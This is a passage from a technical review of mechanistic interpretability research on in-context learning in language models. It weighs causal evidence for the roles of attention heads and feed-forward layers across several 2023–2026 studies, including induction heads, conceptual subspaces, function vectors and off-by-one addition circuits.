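The relations in a prompt can also form a larger structure. Park and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", in a 4 × 4 grid and prompted language models with random walks across it. Each word in the prompt was a neighbour of the word before it, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word.

After several hundred words, Llama-3.1-8B does this well, and its internal vectors come to resemble the grid. If one averages the vectors for each word in a late layer and plots the 16 averages along their two main directions of variation, words that are neighbours on the grid lie next to each other. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this enables it to predict the next word.

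Induction heads offer a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then copying "bird" after the next "apple" gives a valid answer, because consecutive words are always neighbours. The model doesn't need a map. Other researchers tested this explanation by ablating up to 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Without the strongest induction heads, the model became much less accurate, though it still improved as the walk got longer. The plot still showed the grid.
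- Without the strongest previous-token heads, the model stopped improving early in the walk, and the grid disappeared from the plot.
- Without 32 other heads chosen at random, accuracy fell only slightly.

The first result shows that the grid isn't enough for accurate predictions. The second suggests that the grid comes from previous-token heads. Such a head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour, so over many occurrences the average vector for "apple" picks up a little of each neighbouring word. In a toy model, 16 random vectors formed a clear grid after a single step that mixed each one with its neighbours.

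Induction heads probably explain the predictions, but the origin of the grid is less certain. The toy model has no feed-forward layers and leaves out the matrices that transform what a head copies. It also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start. Removing the previous-token heads also disables the induction heads, so that experiment can't show whether the grid itself contributes to the predictions.

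### Conceptual subspaces

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the structure they found in a model's vectors to test whether the model uses it. Their main task is a reverse dictionary. The prompt contains descriptions with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to answer "moon". The examples define the task, but the model learned the link between the description and the word in training, so the prompt only partly defines the relation. Llama-3.1 70B got 75% right with one example and 88% with 24.

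From about the middle of the model onwards, the residual stream at the last position varied mostly along directions that later layers shared. Xu and colleagues call these directions a conceptual subspace. They could change the part of a vector $h$ that lies in the subspace without changing the rest. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

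Patching the subspace near layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, 88% when the words in the examples were corrupted, and 98% when the final description was corrupted. Patching the same number of random directions recovered far less.

Removing the subspace only partly disrupted the task. At the most sensitive layers, the log-probability of the right word fell by a little over 1, which means that its typical probability dropped by more than 60%. Keeping only the subspace preserved most of the performance except in the last layers. The subspace therefore carries enough information for the task, while other directions seem to hold partial copies of that information or alternatives to it.

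Xu and colleagues also moved a concept between prompts with different examples. They took the difference between the vectors for two concepts in one prompt, rotated it to fit the subspace of another prompt and added it there. The answer shifted towards the other concept almost as much as when they took the difference from the same prompt. This gives better evidence that the model uses the relations between the vectors than a plot does, because editing a subspace that merely accompanied the computation would not have changed the answer.

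They then looked for the components that build the subspace. When they corrupted the examples, the influential heads were in layers 17 to 40 and attended mainly to the examples. When they corrupted the final description, the influential heads were mostly in later layers and attended to that description. The influential heads in the early and middle layers had more of their output in the subspace than other heads did.

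From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that attention heads gather information from the examples to construct the subspace, which later layers use to produce the answer. The heads clearly bring in this information, as the timing and attention patterns indicate. But the evidence doesn't establish how much of the subspace the heads build themselves and how much the feed-forward layers build from what the heads deliver. The patches to the residual stream don't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward layers, and the main analysis measures how much each head adds to the subspace but not how much the feed-forward layers add.

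## What feed-forward layers contribute in pretrained language models

After attention heads have found a relation and brought the relevant tokens to the final position, a feed-forward layer can apply a function to those tokens or make the right answer more probable than the alternatives. Feed-forward layers could also help find the relation, by enriching the vectors that heads read or by preparing the keys that heads match. The causal evidence is strongest for feed-forward layers applying a function.

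### Applying a function

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland after one worked example about another country. After every layer, they converted the residual stream at the final position into word probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. The most probable word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The feed-forward layer in layer 19 caused this change by adding a single vector, $o_{\text{city}}$, to the residual stream.

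They then moved this vector into a prompt that has nothing to do with capitals: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China". When Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers from 18 to 23 with $o_{\text{city}}$, the top word became "Beijing". The same addition therefore works for different countries:

$$x_{\text{Poland}} + o_{\text{city}} \approx x_{\text{Warsaw}}, \qquad x_{\text{China}} + o_{\text{city}} \approx x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

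They found similar vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb into the past tense. The effects were consistent in direction but often too weak to change the answer:

| Vector | Right output became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the method worked well for capitalising but less well for the other two functions. It also worked only for one-to-one relations, as one would expect of addition, which moves different inputs to different places and so is poorly suited to cases where several countries share a language.

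These experiments are good causal evidence that a feed-forward layer's output can carry a function from one context to another. But the model learned the link between China and Beijing in training, so the experiments don't show feed-forward layers computing a relation that exists only in the prompt.

#### Recall and copying

Merullo and colleagues also compared answers the model has to transform with answers it can copy. Each prompt contains a worked example, followed by a list of coloured objects and a question about the colour of one of them. The two versions of the prompt differ by a single character: if the example's answer is "Silver", the model should answer "Brown", and if it is "silver", "brown".

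The researchers then removed feed-forward layers, starting from the top of the network. In the 176-billion-parameter model Bloom, removing 24 of them lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the answer had to be capitalised. Accuracy fell by only 17 points when the model could copy the answer unchanged. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the top third of the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy on the capitalised version of the task from 41% to 4.5%. Replacing those layers with the capitalising vector raised accuracy to 29.5%, so a constant vector can do much of what they do in this task.

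Merullo and colleagues have strong evidence that late feed-forward layers help capitalise the answer, but it doesn't support their general conclusion that feed-forward layers recall facts from training while attention copies from the prompt. Both versions of the prompt link the same objects to the same colours, and in both the example sets the format of the answer, so the capitalised version depends on the prompt just as much as the other one. The only knowledge it requires from training is that "Brown" is the capitalised form of "brown". The comparison separates transforming a token from copying it, and a model may have to transform a token to follow a rule in the prompt.

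In the same comparison with capitals, the prompt in the copying version includes the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the model may have already learned the fact in training and because the task becomes much easier when the prompt contains the answer.

The removals also left the lower part of the network untouched. Bloom has 70 layers, so 46 feed-forward layers remained, and any of them could have helped the heads link the object with its colour. The late layers may still contribute to copying even if accuracy stays good without them, because a model can lose their contribution and still rank the right answer first. In Variengien and Winsor's experiments on Pythia-2.8b, late feed-forward layers added to the score of a name that the model retrieved from a story.

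#### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a function that the prompt introduces. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model should complete "3+3=" with 7. It must add normally, then apply an extra "+1" that it can learn only from the examples. All six models they tested could do this to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

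Ye and colleagues used path patching to find out how Gemma-2 9B infers the extra step. They ran it on the unusual prompt and on a prompt with correct sums, then copied activations from the ordinary run along single paths to see which of them turned the answer from 7 back into 6. They found three groups of heads and propose that these work as follows:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model drafts the ordinary answer, 2. At the next token, where the prompt gives 3, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and register the discrepancy.
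2. At the final "=", function-induction heads attend to the answers in the examples and bring the "+1" to the final position. The strongest of them accounted for 27% of the shift between the two prompts by itself.
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to settle the answer.

With 16 examples, Gemma solved 86% of the problems. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with those from the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the six outputs to zero or to their averages had the same effect. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

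Each head contributes only part of the function. The researchers added the heads' outputs to prompts like "2=2, 3=", where the expected answer is 3. One head made the digit one above the input more likely, another made the input digit less likely, and a third made all the higher digits more likely. Together, the outputs of nine heads produced "+1". These function-induction heads resemble the ones that supply function vectors, but in Llama-2 7B they were in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads were in layers 9 to 16.

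The circuit of heads that Ye and colleagues identified doesn't account for the whole effect. On the unusual prompts, the full model's logit for the shifted answer was on average 1.26 higher than its logit for the ordinary sum. With only the circuit active, it was 0.56 lower. On the ordinary prompts, the full model's logit for the shifted answer was 7.17 lower, so the circuit recovers 78% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, but the ordinary sum still has the higher logit. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%.

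When Ye and colleagues patched components at each token position, some feed-forward outputs also had a large effect on the answer. Based on earlier studies of arithmetic, they hypothesize that the attention heads supply "+1" and that later attention and feed-forward layers apply it. They leave the role of the feed-forward layers to future work.

The patching shows that these layers pass on something that differs between the two prompts, but they might help to infer the function instead of executing it. To infer "+1", the model has to subtract its draft from the answer in the example. A head could do this alone if the model placed numbers along a line, since subtraction would then be linear. But Ye and colleagues note that language models often encode numbers as sines and cosines. Subtracting numbers encoded this way involves products, as in the clock network that tests equality. A feed-forward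 layer can approximate these products, but a head's value matrix cannot multiply two parts of a vector together. In Gemma-2 9B, the feed-forward layer of layer 38 comes after three of the previous-token heads, which are in the same layer, and before the strongest function-induction head, which is in layer 39. Patching that feed-forward layer at the example answers, only along the path to the function-induction heads' values, would show whether it helps with the subtraction.

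The same six heads also matter on other tasks that shift an answer, such as replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Gemma does much worse when the shift depends on a condition, as in base 8 addition, where only some sums differ from ordinary addition. In base 8, 25+16 is 43 instead of 41 and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48, but 60+16 is 76 in both systems. Gemma kept the ordinary sum in 93% of the problems that needed no change, but made the right correction in only 14% of problems like 25+16 and 16% of problems like 13+35. With the six heads ablated, it corrected none of them. A feed-forward layer could in principle switch a shift on and off, but Gemma mostly fails to infer the condition from the examples.

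### Sharpening the output

Late feed-forward layers might also raise the probability of an answer the model has already computed. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested attention and feed-forward layers separately on chains of sums. They trained a 12-layer network with GPT-2's design from scratch on this task alone, so it is not a pretrained language model. A typical problem is "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", and the network must output c modulo 23, where numbers start again from 0 after 22. Here a is 5, d is 0 and c is 1. If the first number is 6 instead, a is 10, d is 18 and c is 19.

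After training on problems with up to five steps, the network solved new ones of the same length perfectly, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin and colleagues then patched in activations from a problem with different numbers and measured the relative drop in the right answer's logit:

$$\text{PE} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}} - \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}}$$

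Patching attention had the largest effect in the middle layers, and patching the feed-forward layers had the largest effect in the early and final ones. Lin and colleagues suggest, as "a possible explanation", that early feed-forward layers enhance the features of the numbers and operators, attention passes on the intermediate results, and the last feed-forward layers make the right answer more probable.

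They have separate evidence for the middle part. Each step takes six tokens. When they limited attention to the last six, the network could no longer solve any problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once attention reached back to the previous step. They also changed the early numbers without changing an intermediate result, for example by replacing "a=4+6, d=a+5" with "a=4+1, d=a+10", where d is 15 both times. Patching then had little effect beyond that step, so the network seems to carry the result of each step forward.

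The role of the final feed-forward layers is less certain. Addition modulo 23 is not linear, so these layers may be computing the last sum rather than strengthening an answer the model has already computed. Patching them would have a large effect in either case. Checking whether the right answer already ranks first before these layers act would help distinguish the two. The patches also covered two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens at a time, which makes the boundaries between early, middle and late less precise.

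The pattern may also depend on the training data. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps in training, a model of the same design learned a shortcut that chains the numbers together and goes wrong when a variable is subtracted. On five-step problems in the normal order, accuracy was 92% if no variable was subtracted and 20% if one was.

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed what attention brings in from the context in a trained GPT-style model, starting at a chosen layer. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began at a later layer. They conclude that attention first gathers the context and that feed-forward layers then refine the prediction at each position. The experiment is good evidence that late attention matters less in this model, but it is only suggestive about the feed-forward layers, because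 a small effect of attention doesn't show what the other layers do.

Late layers don't always make a model more certain, either. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave language models short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Using the logit lens, they found that family words were very probable at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. In almost all the models, the probability of these words then dropped in the last few layers. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the longest stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, perhaps partly because the prompts lacked the format used in its training.

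These measurements cover whole layers, so the drop could come from attention, feed-forward layers or both. But Chen and colleagues found that truncating feed-forward weights in Pythia raised the right answer relative to "the", which also suggests that feed-forward layers can work against the answer from the prompt. Sharpening therefore plausibly describes some late feed-forward layers, but none of these interventions isolates this effect.

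### Enriching the inputs

Early layers may have to compute more about a token than its identity before attention heads can use it. Results from Lin and colleagues' network suggest that early feed-forward layers help with this. GPT-2 Small also provides evidence, since it can still do the indirect object identification task when any one feed-forward layer other than the first is removed. These interventions show that the early layers matter, but the claim that they add information about tokens is an interpretation. Removing the first layer also gives every later layer unfamiliar vectors, which could explain the failure.

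Early and middle layers do more of the computation when a relation takes several steps to work out. Curth and colleagues varied the number of steps in the family stories from 2 to 10 and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the patching experiments, they changed one relation in the story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at a single position and layer. If this brings back the original answer when done at the changed word, later positions have not yet received the information they need from that word, and if it does so at the final position, the information has already reached that position.

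In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally began to fall at earlier layers, so information left the word sooner. Recovery at the final position also began to rise earlier on average, but not in a second set of stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues used about 30 stories for each setting and included every story where the change altered the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. The results therefore describe how information moves through the models, but not necessarily how the models solve the task when they succeed.

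The experiment doesn't separate attention from feed-forward layers, because it replaces the whole residual stream at a position. Only attention can move information from the changed word to other positions, so the fall in recovery at that word does show when attention acts. But the model must also combine relations, for instance by concluding that a father's brother is an uncle. A feed-forward layer or later attention heads could do this at any position that has received both facts.

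Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by adjusting all the weights or by adding small trainable corrections to the attention weights only. Both versions learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training. The models with adjusted attention also handled stories of 11 to 15 steps, on which the fully trained models did worse. The models could therefore learn the task without any change to the feed-forward layers. But those layers kept their pretrained weights, which may already encode how family relations combine.

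### Preparing the keys

An earlier attention head writes the tag that an induction head uses as its key. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a similar arrangement for more abstract keys in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contain sentences with made-up labels, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". The model has to label a new sentence, and nothing in its training links "bar" to complaints.

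According to Gao and Gao, each label token stores a key (the class of the sentence before it) and a value (the label itself). When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety reader heads compare its class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. To test this, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class and left its label alone. On prompts with six examples, this lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 2.87. Patching in only the keys at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, lowered it by 2.35. Using a different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08, so the effect depends on the sentence's class, not its wording.

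About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class into the label tokens. Together they account for between 64% and 92% of the effect, although no single head accounts for more than 5%. This is strong causal evidence that attention supplies the keys in this task.

Earlier layers must work out that cold soup and a rude waiter amount to a complaint before a writer head can copy that information to the label. Attention or feed-forward layers could do this, since both process the sentence before the writer heads read it. A feed-forward layer at the label token could also change what the writer heads have written before the reader heads use it, as happens in the small networks where one head gathers several tokens and a feed-forward layer separates them. Feed-forward layers can thus prepare keys, but the evidence from these pretrained models is much stronger for attention's role. In Gao and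 Gao's circuit, the late feed-forward layers have a clearer role, which is to help turn the labels that the reader heads have collected into logits.

### One head against a whole layer

A direct comparison seems to favour feed-forward layers. For *Reading Without a Reader*, Diego Saldaña Ulloa removed the strongest induction head from eight small models, then restored it and removed the feed-forward layer at the same depth. Both times, the measure was how much the model's score for in-context learning fell on a synthetic copying task. The last column compares the head with 24 randomly chosen heads, in standard deviations:

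| Model | Loss without the head | Loss without the feed-forward layer | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

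The paper describes the feed-forward layer's effect as comparable to or larger than the induction head's, citing Pythia-70M as an example. The feed-forward layer had the larger effect in five of the eight models, but in all five, removing the induction head was not significantly worse than removing a random head. In the three models where the induction head clearly mattered, removing it did more damage than removing the feed-forward layer. Pythia-410M did slightly better without the feed-forward layer.

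The two removals also differ greatly in size. A feed-forward layer of standard width has twice as many weights as the attention layer beside it, and these models have 8 to 16 heads per layer, so the feed-forward layer has 16 to 32 times as many weights as one head. The comparison further exaggerates the feed-forward layer's importance relative to the head's because other induction heads can compensate for the removed one, and because removing a whole layer produces unnatural activations. The test compared removing the head with removing random heads, but had no similar control for the feed-forward layer, such as removing one at another depth.

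The size of a removal can distort such comparisons, as another experiment in the paper shows. Saldaña Ulloa removed single heads, attention layers and feed-forward layers in turn and tried to measure whether each removal harmed one ability more than another. Three measures mostly tracked the overall damage to the model, and the largest removals appeared selective on all three.

Pythia's design limits what the figure of 2.16 can mean. Attention and feed-forward layers at the same depth run in parallel, so the feed-forward layer never receives what the induction head beside it has just copied. Removing the feed-forward layer therefore can't have interrupted further processing of that copy at the same depth. The feed-forward layer may have prepared inputs for later heads, worked on tokens copied by earlier ones, or done something unrelated to copying that the model needs for any prediction.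 Removing the whole attention layer as well, and repeating both removals at other depths, would make the comparison fairer.
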